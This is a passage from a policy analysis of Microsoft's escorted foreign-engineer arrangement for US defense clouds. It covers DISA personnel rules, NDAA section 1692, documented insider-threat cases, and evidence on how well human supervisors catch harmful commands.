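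FedRAMP approved GCC High largely because agencies across Washington were already using it. Agencies may deploy a product while FedRAMP is still reviewing it, and many had done so. The Justice and Energy departments now rely on GCC High, as do parts of the defense sector. Once agencies depend on a product, rejecting it would disrupt the agencies FedRAMP is supposed to protect, and the provider has less reason to answer FedRAMP's questions quickly.

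Microsoft says it supplied "comprehensive documentation" throughout the review and fixed the problems reviewers found "where possible". The GSA said FedRAMP's role is to assess whether providers have supplied enough information for agencies to use a service, but the reviewers had complained that they received too little. The GSA also said the program now has stronger oversight.

The Trump administration's cuts have also left FedRAMP with roughly two dozen employees, and its annual budget of $10 million is the lowest in a decade. Over the same period, it has reported record numbers of authorizations. People who used to work for the program told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. Even a diligent team of that size would struggle to question a few paragraphs deep in a 125-page plan.

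In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly deceiving agencies about how secure the company's cloud platform was and whether it met FedRAMP's standards. She pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself. Such cases might make providers more careful to avoid false statements, but an accurate statement that leaves something out is probably harder to prosecute.

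### The personnel rules in January 2025

The department's rules on foreign staff looked strict when Microsoft submitted its plan. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), released on January 30, set citizenship requirements by Impact Level. Anyone could work on systems at level 2, which covers information that is not controlled. At levels 4 and 5, everyone with access to the systems or the data had to be a US citizen, a US national or a "US person", a legal category that includes permanent residents. "No Foreign persons may have such access," DISA wrote. At level 6, only US citizens qualified.

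The guide also required background investigations, which the government grades in tiers from 1 to 5. Level 4 required at least a Tier 2 investigation. At level 5, the minimum was generally Tier 2 for staff who could not reach customers' data and Tier 4 for those who could. As an exception, DISA allowed a subordinate with only a Tier 2 investigation to have just-in-time access to that data if the supervising administrator had passed a Tier 4 investigation.

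In the personnel section, DISA mentioned escorts only for people without electronic access, such as janitors and maintenance workers who enter server rooms. At levels 4 and 5, these people needed either a Tier 2 investigation or "a proper escort". DISA included no similar exception in that section for an engineer abroad who directs someone else's commands.

Microsoft's arrangement could comply with the citizenship and screening rules only if "access" was read narrowly. Microsoft and DISA both said that engineers under escort had no direct access. If writing commands for someone else to paste doesn't count as access, the rules don't apply to the engineers who write them.

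That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the section. DISA said the department was mainly concerned about staff who could gain access to its information or had "responsibilities that can affect the security" of the technology holding it. An engineer who writes a firewall update for a defense system surely has such responsibilities. Microsoft's own plan also described what the unscreened staff received as "access."

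The arrangement might also have been acceptable as an alternative to what the guide required. The guide let a provider propose an equivalent to any requirement, and DISA would judge it case by case. DISA has not said publicly whether it ever accepted escorting on that basis.

The guide was more lenient about skills. The department has qualification standards for its cyber workforce, but DISA did not apply them to commercial providers at levels 2 to 5, citing the difficulty of changing how a company that also serves other customers hires and trains people. Providers still had to train their security staff, and assessors checked that they did, but the department's standards set no minimum level of technical skill for commercial providers' escorts.

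Defense procurement rules separately require cloud providers to keep government data in the United States or its outlying areas, with some exceptions. An arrangement like Microsoft's could satisfy this rule because the data stayed in those locations even though the engineer was abroad.

### The September 2025 revision

After the exposé, the department revised the guide. ProPublica reported in September 2025 that only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" could now work on the department's cloud systems. Escorts must be "technically qualified" in any code, system or technology they give a foreign worker access to. Providers must also keep audit logs of the identities of the escort and the escorted engineer, the country of origin, the commands executed and the settings changed. Microsoft said it was committed to implementing the new requirements.

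The revision ended the use of engineers in China but gave escorted work from other countries a firmer basis. In January, DISA had barred foreign persons from access at levels 4 and 5 and made no provision for escorting remote work. The revised guide expressly provided for escorted foreign engineers and set conditions for them. The department thus adopted the softer position that Hegseth's office took in August, rather than his July call to exclude all foreign engineers.

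Requiring qualified escorts addressed the main complaint about Microsoft's arrangement and restored a condition from the federal guidelines for on-site repairs. Applying this requirement strictly would be expensive, because people who understand a cloud service well enough to qualify can usually get better-paid work than escorting.

The requirement that escorts be qualified could easily be applied loosely. The passages ProPublica quotes from the guide don't mention a test or certificate that an escort must hold. If the provider decides who is qualified and an assessor it pays checks the paperwork, the requirement could add an accurate statement to the security plan without ensuring that escorts can do the job.

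The new logs have to connect the two people and the command in one record. This should help investigators, who would otherwise have to search tickets and chat messages for the engineer behind a suspicious command.

"Country of origin" can be ambiguous, as with an engineer who was born in China, holds a Canadian passport and works in Dublin. ProPublica described the change as a ban on "China-based" personnel, which suggests that location matters most, but the phrase "from non-adversarial countries" could also refer to citizenship.

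### The June 2026 release

DISA has since revised the guide again. Release 7, dated June 30, 2026, was current in August, when a firm that prepares cloud providers for these assessments published a commentary on it, InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the name the administration now uses for the Defense Department.)

According to InfusionPoints, all of a provider's personnel with access to the systems are administrators under the new release, which it says can include developers, contractors, vendors and on-call staff, whatever their job titles. The minimum background investigation is now Tier 3 at levels 4, 5 and 6. The minimum for level 4 was Tier 2 in January 2025, and the higher requirement could apply to a large part of a provider's workforce.

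InfusionPoints also reads the release as allowing escorts only for people who have physical access but no electronic access, such as those cleaning a server room or delivering equipment. On this reading, anyone who can connect remotely, execute commands, view protected information or provide technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves. An escort could therefore no longer stand in for an engineer's own eligibility, whichever country the engineer works from. The requirements would apply even to the "view-only" access that the Pentagon described in August 2025 if the engineer could see protected information.

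Relying too heavily on this commentary would be unwise. InfusionPoints sells readiness reviews for the new release, so it benefits when providers take a broad view of their obligations. It concedes that "access" still needs to be interpreted for each provider's systems. The commentary also does not discuss the September 2025 rule on technically qualified escorts, which leaves open whether DISA dropped that rule, moved it or kept it alongside the physical-access rule.

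Providers may also have time to adjust. A company whose staff don't yet meet the Tier 3 requirement can record the gap in a "plan of action and milestones", with target dates and temporary safeguards, and agree on interim access with the responsible official. InfusionPoints argues for a formal phase-in because the government controls the pace of the investigations. That is a fair point, but it also means practice could differ from the written rule for some time.

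### Section 1692: location or citizenship?

On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-60. Section 1692 bans adversaries' access to the department's cloud. As ProPublica describes it, the law requires the defense secretary to block direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban is harder to undo in a statute than in DISA's guide, which the agency can rewrite at any time.

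Published accounts disagree about whom this covers. ProPublica reports that the law applies to anyone "based in" those countries. The Department of War Office of Inspector General, the military's internal watchdog, also refers to location in the title of an audit it announced in March 2026, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors Located in Countries of Concern* (2026). According to the announcement, the audit responds to a requirement in the act and its explanatory statement. But GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors from three days before the signing, describes a ban on *citizens* of countries of concern, with or without a US supervisor.

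The citizenship test appears in an earlier proposal by Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican on the House Armed Services Committee. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025) would have barred any citizen of a foreign country of concern from maintaining, using or accessing the department's cloud, "regardless of whether the individual is supervised" by an American. GovWin IQ's summary closely matches the amendment, and both include a review of existing cloud contracts.

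Congress may well have changed the wording afterwards. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says that leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final act from the versions each chamber had passed. The difference in titles is also a small sign of a change. Stefanik's title referred to individuals "who are not citizens of the United States or allied countries", while GovWin IQ gives the title of section 1692 as a ban on "certain individuals".

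Location therefore seems the more likely test, but a contractor deciding whom to employ should rely on the statute's text rather than these summaries. The table compares the two readings with the January 2025 guide and assumes that each person passes any investigation the guide requires.

| Engineer with access at level 4 or 5 | January 2025 guide | Section 1692, if it turns on location | Section 1692, if it turns on citizenship |
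|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen working in Shanghai | Allowed | Barred | Not barred |
| Chinese citizen and US permanent resident in Seattle | Allowed | Not barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen without US residency, working in Vancouver | Barred | Not barred | Barred |
| Indian citizen working in Hyderabad | Barred | Not barred | Not barred |

Only DISA's guide applies to the engineer in Hyderabad, whether the law is based on location or citizenship. The law adds most to the guide for the American in Shanghai if it is based on location, and for the permanent resident in Seattle if it is based on citizenship.

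Stefanik's draft defined direct access to include working through a proxy, if this lets the person modify or configure the system. That seems to cover an engineer who gives an escort commands to paste. The draft defined indirect access as obtaining technical or security information from the system, including its configuration, performance metrics and access logs.

Under those definitions, Microsoft could not have relied on the claim that its engineers had no direct access, because an engineer in China who only read error messages that an escort copied into a chat would have been obtaining information from the system. If the enacted law kept the definitions, providers would have to control what staff in adversarial countries can learn about the department's systems, including through shared monitoring dashboards and support tickets. If it left the terms undefined, the department would have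 to decide what counts as indirect access.

The law also required the secretary to brief the congressional defense committees on the changes by June 1, 2026, and requires annual briefings for the following three years. ProPublica reports that the annual briefings must include updates on security incidents and on how well the controls work. It is not clear from public reporting whether the first briefing took place. The Inspector General had apparently not published a report on its audit by early October 2026. The audit's findings could be especially useful because providers do not pay the Inspector General.

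### What remains allowed

Engineers from India, Ireland or Romania can still work on some defense systems. At level 2, DISA placed no citizenship restriction on a provider's staff in January 2025, so only the later ban on adversarial countries limits who may do the work. The current guide sets the rule at levels 4 and 5. The September 2025 revision allowed escorted engineers from non-adversarial countries, but under the June 2026 release, as InfusionPoints reads it, escorting is not a substitute for eligibility. By every account, Section 1692 concerns only adversarial countries, so DISA could permit remote escorting again, or end it clearly, without a vote in Congress.

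No equivalent ban covers civilian agencies. FedRAMP requires a provider to screen people before giving them access, but each agency must specify the kind of investigation it wants, as DISA notes in its guide. The Justice Department or the Environmental Protection Agency could write a rule on citizenship or location into its own contracts. An agency that has not done so depends largely on the provider's policy. Microsoft promised in 2025 to change its support for the Government Community Cloud, but a company can go back on a promise more easily than it can ignore a legal requirement.

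No general US rule bars foreign engineers from the systems that banks, hospitals and other commercial customers rent. Export controls can restrict which foreigners see certain technical data, and a Justice Department rule limits access from countries of concern to bulk sensitive personal data about Americans. Otherwise, customers have only the protections in their contracts. This is also true of most AI developers, although those that supply the Pentagon may face further requirements under section 1513 of the 2025 act (reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program*).

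## How much risk does it add to have privileged staff abroad?

Privileged staff in China add a risk that staff in most other countries do not. Chinese intelligence officers can order them to help, and US authorities can neither protect them if they refuse nor arrest them if they comply. The added risk seems smaller in friendlier countries, where it depends more on pay, hiring checks and the security of the staff's own computers. Nobody has published a good estimate of either risk. The evidence consists of some statutes, a handful of criminal cases and companies' accounts of their own breaches.

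Giving someone privileged access creates four main risks. The government where they live can compel them to use it on its behalf, a criminal or spy can recruit them, they may have been hired under a false identity, or an outsider can take over their account. Moving the job abroad changes some of these risks a lot and others very little.

### China's intelligence law

China's legislature adopted the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Tanner (2017) translates the relevant provisions in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*. Under Article 7, every organization and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Under Article 14, intelligence agencies "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". Citizens must also protect any intelligence secrets they learn, so an engineer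 who received a demand probably could not tell his employer about it.

Article 28 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) punishes obstruction of intelligence work with a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or with prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The intelligence agency may also recommend that the person's employer dismiss them. As Tanner points out, the law does not define obstruction, so people who decline to help cannot be sure they are safe from punishment.

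Scholars disagree about how far these duties reach. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued in the Financial Times that Western fears were overblown, and *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (The Diplomat, 2019) was a reply. The law's text offers some support for a narrow reading, under which a citizen might have to help catch spies but would not have to copy an American customer's files. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of individuals, and Article 27 lets people report agencies that exceed their powers. Article 11 is about gathering information on foreign-backed acts that endanger China.

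Tanner reads the law much more broadly. The law ties intelligence work to a concept of national security that includes almost any subject, and it covers collection abroad as well as at home. It contains no explicit right to refuse and no procedure for stopping an improper demand. In the United States, by contrast, companies and foundations have filed many lawsuits challenging intelligence agencies' requests for information.

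Tanner and Carlsson also interpret the drafting history differently. A draft from May 2017 listed companies among those who had to help, but the final text refers to "organizations" without naming companies. Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the law, although officers could still approach a company's staff as individual citizens. Carlsson (2025), in the Swedish analysis *Kinas underrättelselag*, thinks they deliberately chose a word broad enough to cover every kind of organization. In her view, the law binds a foreign company's branch in China but not the parent company abroad. The disagreement makes little difference for an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, because Article 7 applies to citizens directly.

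The law's wording may not matter much. Carlsson argues that it confirmed an existing practice, since Chinese citizens already had little ability to resist officials in a party-controlled legal system. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that any citizen or company would find it difficult "to meaningfully resist a direct request from security forces". The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, is more cautious, warning only that Chinese security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist intelligence efforts.

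### The charges against a Zoom employee

The closest documented case of a Chinese state order to an American company's staff involves Zoom, the video-meeting company. In December 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *China-Based Executive at U.S. Telecommunications Company Charged with Disrupting Video Meetings* announced charges against Xinjiang Jin, who worked for Zoom in China. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to end at least four meetings at the Chinese government's direction, Reuters reported. The meetings commemorated the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, and some involved dissidents who had survived it.

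Prosecutors also accused Jin of sending dissidents' personal information to the Chinese government, according to TechTarget's *Zoom China exec accused of working for government*. Zoom fired him and put several other employees on leave. He faced up to 10 years in prison but was not in US custody when prosecutors announced the case.

Axios' *U.S. charges China-based Zoom employee for disrupting Tiananmen commemoration event* (2020) concluded that fears about Chinese pressure on companies' local staff were "a reality". That conclusion is too strong to rest on a complaint that no court has tested. Jin, the employee charged, was also unusual because his job was to deal with Chinese law enforcement and intelligence services, so officials did not have to seek out an engineer and threaten him in secret. Still, if the allegations are true, the Chinese government used an American company's employee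 against the company's users, and American prosecutors could do little except publish the charges.

### Other governments that can compel engineers

China is one of many countries that can force technical staff to help the authorities. India's Information Technology Act lets agencies require whoever is in charge of a computer to give them access and help decrypt its contents. Anyone who refuses can be imprisoned for up to seven years. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act and Australia's Assistance and Access Act let officials require technical help from communications companies, largely in secret. Russia requires online messaging services to give its security service the means of decrypting messages. The United States can also order cloud providers to hand over data, so a bank in Paris or New Delhi could have similar concerns about a provider's engineers in Seattle.

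Countries differ most importantly in whether a court can block the government's demand and whether that government is hostile to the customer. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) found that foreign ownership is not a security threat in itself, but that China's legal and extra-legal power over companies based there is unique. The study was about Chinese companies, so it applies less directly to an American company with an office in Shanghai. But its reasoning also applies to the staff in that office, who live under the same authorities.

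For a US defense customer, then, the Indian government is much less likely to compel an engineer in Hyderabad than the Chinese government is to compel one in Shanghai. India could do so, but it has less reason than China to damage its relationship with the US and a large local industry to get American military data.

### Bribes and recruitment

Criminals can bribe staff in any country. In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents. The agents used their ordinary support tools to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers, including addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. They could not access passwords or the keys that control customers' money. The criminals wanted the records to pose as Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency.

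The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase for keeping quiet. Coinbase refused, fired the agents and offered the same sum as a reward for information about the criminals. It told investors that the affair might cost $180 million to $400 million.

This was a lot of damage, given that support agents have less access than almost anyone else who works on a cloud. Offshoring probably made the bribes cheaper, since a payment that would barely interest an engineer in San Francisco may exceed a support agent's annual salary elsewhere. But the American escorts were also poorly paid, so low pay isn't confined to foreign offices.

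Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a software engineer at Google in California when he copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. He uploaded them to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. He pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. During this period he was also secretly involved with technology companies in China.

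Google didn't discover those uploads until months after they had ended. According to prosecutors, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023 to make it look as if Ding was working there while he was in China. A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

The files were design documents that Ding could open as an employee, so he did not need administrator rights over customers' machines to take them. The case is therefore better evidence about insiders in general than about cloud maintenance. It does show that someone working in an American office, for an American employer with a well-funded security team, can copy valuable material for a year without being stopped.

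An intelligence service can also combine recruitment with its legal powers. Daum told ProPublica that the service could place a trained officer in a support job or press people already in those jobs for information. The second approach may not feel much like recruitment to an engineer, who need only answer some questions about how a system works.

### Workers with false identities

Since at least 2024, the FBI has warned that North Koreans are using stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies. They rely on helpers in the United States. The company sends a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home, where a helper keeps it running, often alongside many others in a "laptop farm". The worker connects to it from abroad and appears to the employer to be working in a place like New Jersey or Arizona.

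In June 2025 investigators searched 21 known or suspected laptop farms in 14 states, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated, Nationwide Actions* reports the seizure of about 200 computers and 29 financial accounts. Prosecutors said North Koreans had obtained work at more than 100 American companies with the help of people in the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan.

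Two of the American helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were later sentenced to prison, Kejia Wang for nine years. The scheme they assisted used the stolen identities of at least 80 people and earned North Korea more than $5 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In November 2025, four more Americans and a Ukrainian who dealt in identities pleaded guilty in related cases, according to the department's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*.

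Most of these workers seem to have wanted their salaries, which help pay for North Korea's weapons programs. But prosecutors charged four North Koreans with using such jobs to steal their employers' virtual currency, according to ABC News' *Justice Department charges 4 North Koreans with posing as IT workers* (2025). Officials also said that some workers had gained access to sensitive data, according to CBS News' *North Korea duped U.S. companies in tech-worker scheme*. The FBI has warned of data extortion and the theft of proprietary information, as summarized in Crowell's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025).

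None of these announcements identifies a cloud provider that gave a North Korean worker administrator rights. But the scheme is a serious problem for any policy that relies on where staff say they are. The companies thought they had hired people in the United States, so they would have believed they were complying with a US-only rule. An engineer who comes to an office in Hyderabad every day, where colleagues know her and the employer has checked her documents in person, is much harder to impersonate than a remote worker with an address in Ohio.

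### Stolen accounts

An outsider can also use a support worker's access without the worker's knowledge. In January 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ took control of a support engineer's computer at Sitel, a contractor for Okta, whose software manages logins for thousands of organizations. In March the hackers posted screenshots online. Okta at first warned that the intrusion might have affected up to 366 customers.

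Okta's final investigation found a much smaller breach. The intruders had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and viewed information about two customers in a support tool. They had not managed to reset passwords or change any customer's settings. Okta ended its relationship with the contractor.

The damage was small because the engineer's tool could do little on its own and the intruders had little time. An administrator's account would have given them far more access. The country where the engineer worked played no obvious part in the attack, and a contractor in Texas could have caused the same problem. Outsourcing may have contributed, because Okta depended on the security of another company's network, and Okta's customers didn't learn about the intrusion for two months.

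### The SharePoint team

In July 2025 Microsoft announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had exploited flaws in SharePoint, its internal document-sharing software for organizations. They had entered the systems of hundreds of companies and government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons. In early August ProPublica reported that a team of Microsoft engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years.

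ProPublica based its report on screenshots from Microsoft's internal work-tracking system, which showed that employees in China had recently fixed bugs in SharePoint OnPrem. The hackers attacked this version, which customers install on their own servers. Microsoft said that a US-based engineer supervised the team, that managers reviewed the team's code and that the company was already moving the work elsewhere.

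The team's access differed from that of the engineers who worked with escorts. Customers ran this version of SharePoint themselves, so the team could maintain it without logging in to their servers. But the team worked on code that would run on those servers, and it could learn about flaws before customers received a fix. A spy could use that knowledge to attack organizations whose systems the team never accessed.

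The known dates do not show that anything like this happened. Microsoft found that hackers were exploiting the flaws by July 7, the day before it released a patch. The hackers found a way around that patch, and Microsoft then issued a stronger one. The attack's start just before the first patch could mean that somebody leaked the details, but several groups of people knew about the weaknesses by then. A security researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and Microsoft gives some security companies advance information about its patches. The hackers might also have found the flaws independently.

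The team's location in China is weak evidence by itself that it was connected to the attack. It had maintained SharePoint for years, so any Chinese attack on the product during that time would have coincided with its work. Evidence of a connection would have to be more specific, such as a record showing that someone on the team opened the relevant bug reports before July 7 and passed them on. Nobody has published such evidence, and ProPublica itself says it is unclear whether the team had any role.

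The reported damage at the two agencies was also limited. A Homeland Security spokesperson said there was no evidence that the hackers had taken data from the department, and the Energy Department said the attack had "minimally impacted" it.

### Location and loyalty

People who want to keep such work out of China argue that the location itself is the danger. *The Pentagon Has Given China Access to Its Systems for Over a Decade* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, claims that the Pentagon let Beijing into its systems "not through a breach, but by design". Harry Coker, a former CIA and NSA executive, told ProPublica that he and his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that". David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer at DISA, said the engineer in China was "probably in the Chinese intelligence service".

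No public evidence supports Mihelcic's "probably," and FDD treats an opportunity for Beijing as if Beijing had taken it. Coker's remark is more persuasive because it concerns incentives. An intelligence service that would otherwise spend years breaking into a defense system has good reason to talk to people who already help run it.

The argument about legal recourse is also strong. Ding worked in California, and a jury convicted him. Jin was outside US custody when prosecutors charged him. In the North Korean cases, the people known to have gone to prison are the helpers in the United States. The threat of prison may deter an engineer in Seattle from selling access, but it does much less to deter an engineer whose own government is asking for access.

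Microsoft's policy of treating everyone with access as a possible risk is a good rule for designing controls, since the Ding case shows that domestic staff need watching too. But the risk can still vary by country, although the former Microsoft engineer Matthew Erickson seemed to think it was the same everywhere. A company should have these controls wherever its staff work, and it may also reasonably avoid placing privileged staff in countries whose governments might use them to break into its systems.

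Citizenship is a worse guide to this risk than location. According to Carlsson, China's intelligence law also binds Chinese citizens who live abroad, but officers in Beijing can detain someone in Shanghai more easily than someone in Vancouver. They can still use family or property in China to pressure people abroad, including those who hold another passport. China has also claimed that Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen in its custody, resumed his Chinese nationality. Screening by citizenship would clear a naturalized American whose parents live in Shanghai but exclude a Chinese citizen in Seattle with no close relatives in China.

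Adding family background to fix the test would soon mean suspecting everyone of Chinese descent. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that the law has already led other countries to scrutinize all Chinese citizens and companies. Such scrutiny is unfair to the great majority, who have never helped an intelligence service and never will, and it discourages engineers whom an American provider might badly want to hire.

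Suspicion of individual engineers can be unfair even when the security concern is real. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer on a team of 200 has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of giving in to a recruiter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gives in is then about 18 percent in a year and 86 percent over ten years. Anyone who accused a particular engineer would almost certainly be wrong, but the team as a whole would be a serious risk. Moving the work to another country helps only as far as it lowers each engineer's chance of giving in, and nobody knows what that chance is in Shanghai, Hyderabad or Seattle.

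The documented cases suggest that rules about location would have prevented some incidents and missed others.

| Case | Where the person with access worked | Would a ban on staff in China have helped? | Would a US-only rule have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, 2020 | China | Yes, if the allegations are true | Yes, if the allegations are true |
| Okta, 2022 | An outside contractor | No | Probably not |
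| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | California | No | No |
| North Korean IT workers | Abroad, posing as US residents | No, since employers did not know where they were | No, since employers thought they were following one |
| Coinbase, disclosed 2025 | "Overseas" | No, unless the agents were in China | It would have excluded these agents, but criminals can bribe Americans too |

A ban on privileged work from China looks justified for defense systems, because the customer is an obvious target and the provider can afford to hire elsewhere. The case for excluding engineers in India or Ireland is much weaker. The provider would lose people who know the systems, and repairs might then take longer or fall to less experienced staff, which is also a security problem. In-person identity checks and better pay for support agents would probably do more to prevent impersonation and bribery than a US-only rule.

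### What the known cases leave out

The cases above came to light partly because the perpetrators did things that other people noticed. The Coinbase criminals demanded a ransom, Lapsus$ posted its screenshots, and the Zoom meetings ended while people were using them. A careful spy would do none of these things, so the public record probably underrepresents espionage relative to theft.

Privileged work can also make spying hard to detect. An engineer who reads a configuration file during a repair leaves the same log entry whether or not he later tells someone what was in it. People involved told ProPublica that foreign engineers learned detailed facts about how the federal cloud worked, even with an escort present. They could pass on those facts from memory, without copying a file or typing a harmful command. If hackers later used the information to break in from outside, investigators might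 never connect the break-in to a repair months earlier.

For this reason, the absence of any proven attack through the escort arrangement should change people's minds only a little. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a spy exploited it, and that such spying comes to light one time in ten, should lower the estimate to about 28 percent after hearing of no cases. If such spying comes to light nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent. Results from the Pentagon's search of the engineers' code could justify a larger change.

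## Can a supervisor stop a privileged engineer from doing harm?

A supervisor who understands the work can stop a privileged engineer from doing some kinds of harm by acting before a command runs. But experiments with software developers suggest that even skilled reviewers miss many flaws. The safest arrangements therefore limit what the engineer can run, which makes sense whether the engineer is onshore or offshore.

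### What a supervisor needs

To stop a privileged engineer from doing harm, a supervisor has to see everything that runs, have time to read each command, understand it and be free to refuse it. If any of these is missing, the supervisor can often do little more than watch.

Understanding a command means predicting what it will do on a particular system. *ShellVis* (2026), which presents a tool for testing scripts, gives the example of a script that deletes the user directories named in a text file. A blank line in the file gives the script an empty name, which might make it delete the directory that contains all the others. Someone could read the whole script and miss this, because the problem is in the file. The tool runs scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage. Supervisors could test an engineer's script in the same way, although a saboteur could write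 one that does nothing harmful until it runs on the real system.

A supervisor can easily find time to review a planned update, but not a change made during an outage. An engineer with bad intentions could wait for an outage, when everyone wants the service restored and few people will insist on having a line of code explained.

A supervisor who blocks a sound repair may prolong an outage and will have to justify the refusal afterwards. Insight Global's escorts were in a poor position to refuse because they took direction from the engineers they supervised. Supervisors need a manager outside the repair team who will back them, and an expert they can call when a command is unclear.

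A supervisor watching an engineer's screen may not see everything the engineer's commands do. A script can call a second script, download a program or schedule a task to run after the session ends. To see everything, the supervisor would have to read all of these files and make sure that nobody changed them before they ran.

### Six forms of supervision

The table lists six forms of supervision from weakest to strongest. The order is a judgment about how much each form depends on someone noticing harm in time. It is not based on measured results.

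| Form | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a shared screen | Open browsing through data; a long misuse that the watcher can interrupt | Any command that does its damage in seconds |
| Typing for the engineer | Commands that the typist recognizes as harmful; use of the system after the session | Harm in commands or scripts that the typist cannot follow |
| View-only session, in which a qualified operator writes the commands | The engineer's own commands and scripts | Bad advice that sounds right; whatever the engineer reads on the screen |
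| Pre-approved procedures | Every command outside the approved set | Misuse of an approved command; faults that no procedure covers |
| Review by a second qualified engineer | Many mistakes, and sabotage that a colleague can recognize | Subtle flaws; a hasty reviewer; two people working together |
| Changes only through reviewed and signed code | Improvised changes to a live system | Harmful code that reviewers approve; emergency logins that bypass the process |

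A supervisor watching a shared screen can end the session, but a command may delete a database or send out a file before the supervisor has finished reading it. If the supervisor types the commands for the engineer, there is time to check each one before it runs, and the engineer never has a login. This helps only if the supervisor knows enough to recognize a harmful command, and Microsoft's escorts often did not.

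In a view-only session, the engineer can see the system and give advice, but a qualified operator writes the commands. DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency, described escorting in roughly these terms. A session is not view-only if the escort pastes in a block of the engineer's commands, whatever the provider calls it. To sabotage the system in a view-only session, the engineer would have to persuade a competent operator to do it. The engineer could still memorize or photograph the screen, so the operator should hide customer data and share only the lines needed for the diagnosis.

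With pre-approved procedures, experts test a set of commands in advance, when there is less pressure, and the engineer can run only those. The commands might restart one storage node or renew a certificate. Google's safe proxy works partly like this. But an engineer could still restart the wrong machine, or all of them at once. Providers also tend to call in specialists for faults that no procedure covers, as in Microsoft's West US outage of February 2026.

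A second qualified engineer can review commands that nobody anticipated. Requiring every change to go through reviewed and signed code is a stronger control, because the engineer then doesn't need a live session. The system runs only code with a valid signature, and the exact text of each change remains available for inspection. Both methods depend on how well people review the changes.

### How often reviewers find a flaw

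Larissa Braz of the University of Zurich and her colleagues ran two online experiments on how often people notice security flaws when reviewing code. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines with a planted security flaw. Eighty of them got a textbook error that lets an attacker rewrite a database query, and 52 found it. The other 66 got a less familiar flaw, in which the program accepted a negative number it should have rejected, and only 14 found it.

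The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 people found it, but 60 still did not.

Reviewers find more security flaws when they are asked to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 participants review a code change with two planted flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated method of protecting passwords. Of the 33 participants given no special instructions, one found the first flaw and seven found the second. Of the 41 told to look for security problems, 19 found the first and 25 found the second. Adding a security checklist made no significant difference.

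One participant who missed the password flaw had assumed there would be a separate security assessment. Microsoft's arrangement may have encouraged similar thinking, since the escort, the internal reviewer and the people monitoring the logs could each expect one of the others to catch a problem.

The planted flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise, so people would probably find deliberate sabotage less often. But the participants were volunteers looking at unfamiliar code, and engineers should do better on a system they maintain every day. Given these results, it seems unlikely that an escort with little programming experience would catch most harmful scripts, though the results don't give a detection rate for escorts.

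Sabotage is also rare, and people are bad at noticing rare things. In visual search tests, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of cases, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 students were less accurate at detecting malicious emails when these made up 1 percent of the total. Research on baggage screening, reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, suggests this happens partly because people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there when threats are rare.

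Having two people search together did not improve the detection of rare targets in the visual tests, so a second escort with the same training might add little. Short bursts of frequent targets, followed by feedback, did improve detection, but people also raised more false alarms. A cloud provider could similarly slip harmless test commands into escorts' work and tell them which ones they missed. Pictures and emails are very different from maintenance commands, so the effect could be larger or smaller for escorts.

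### Where signed code can fail

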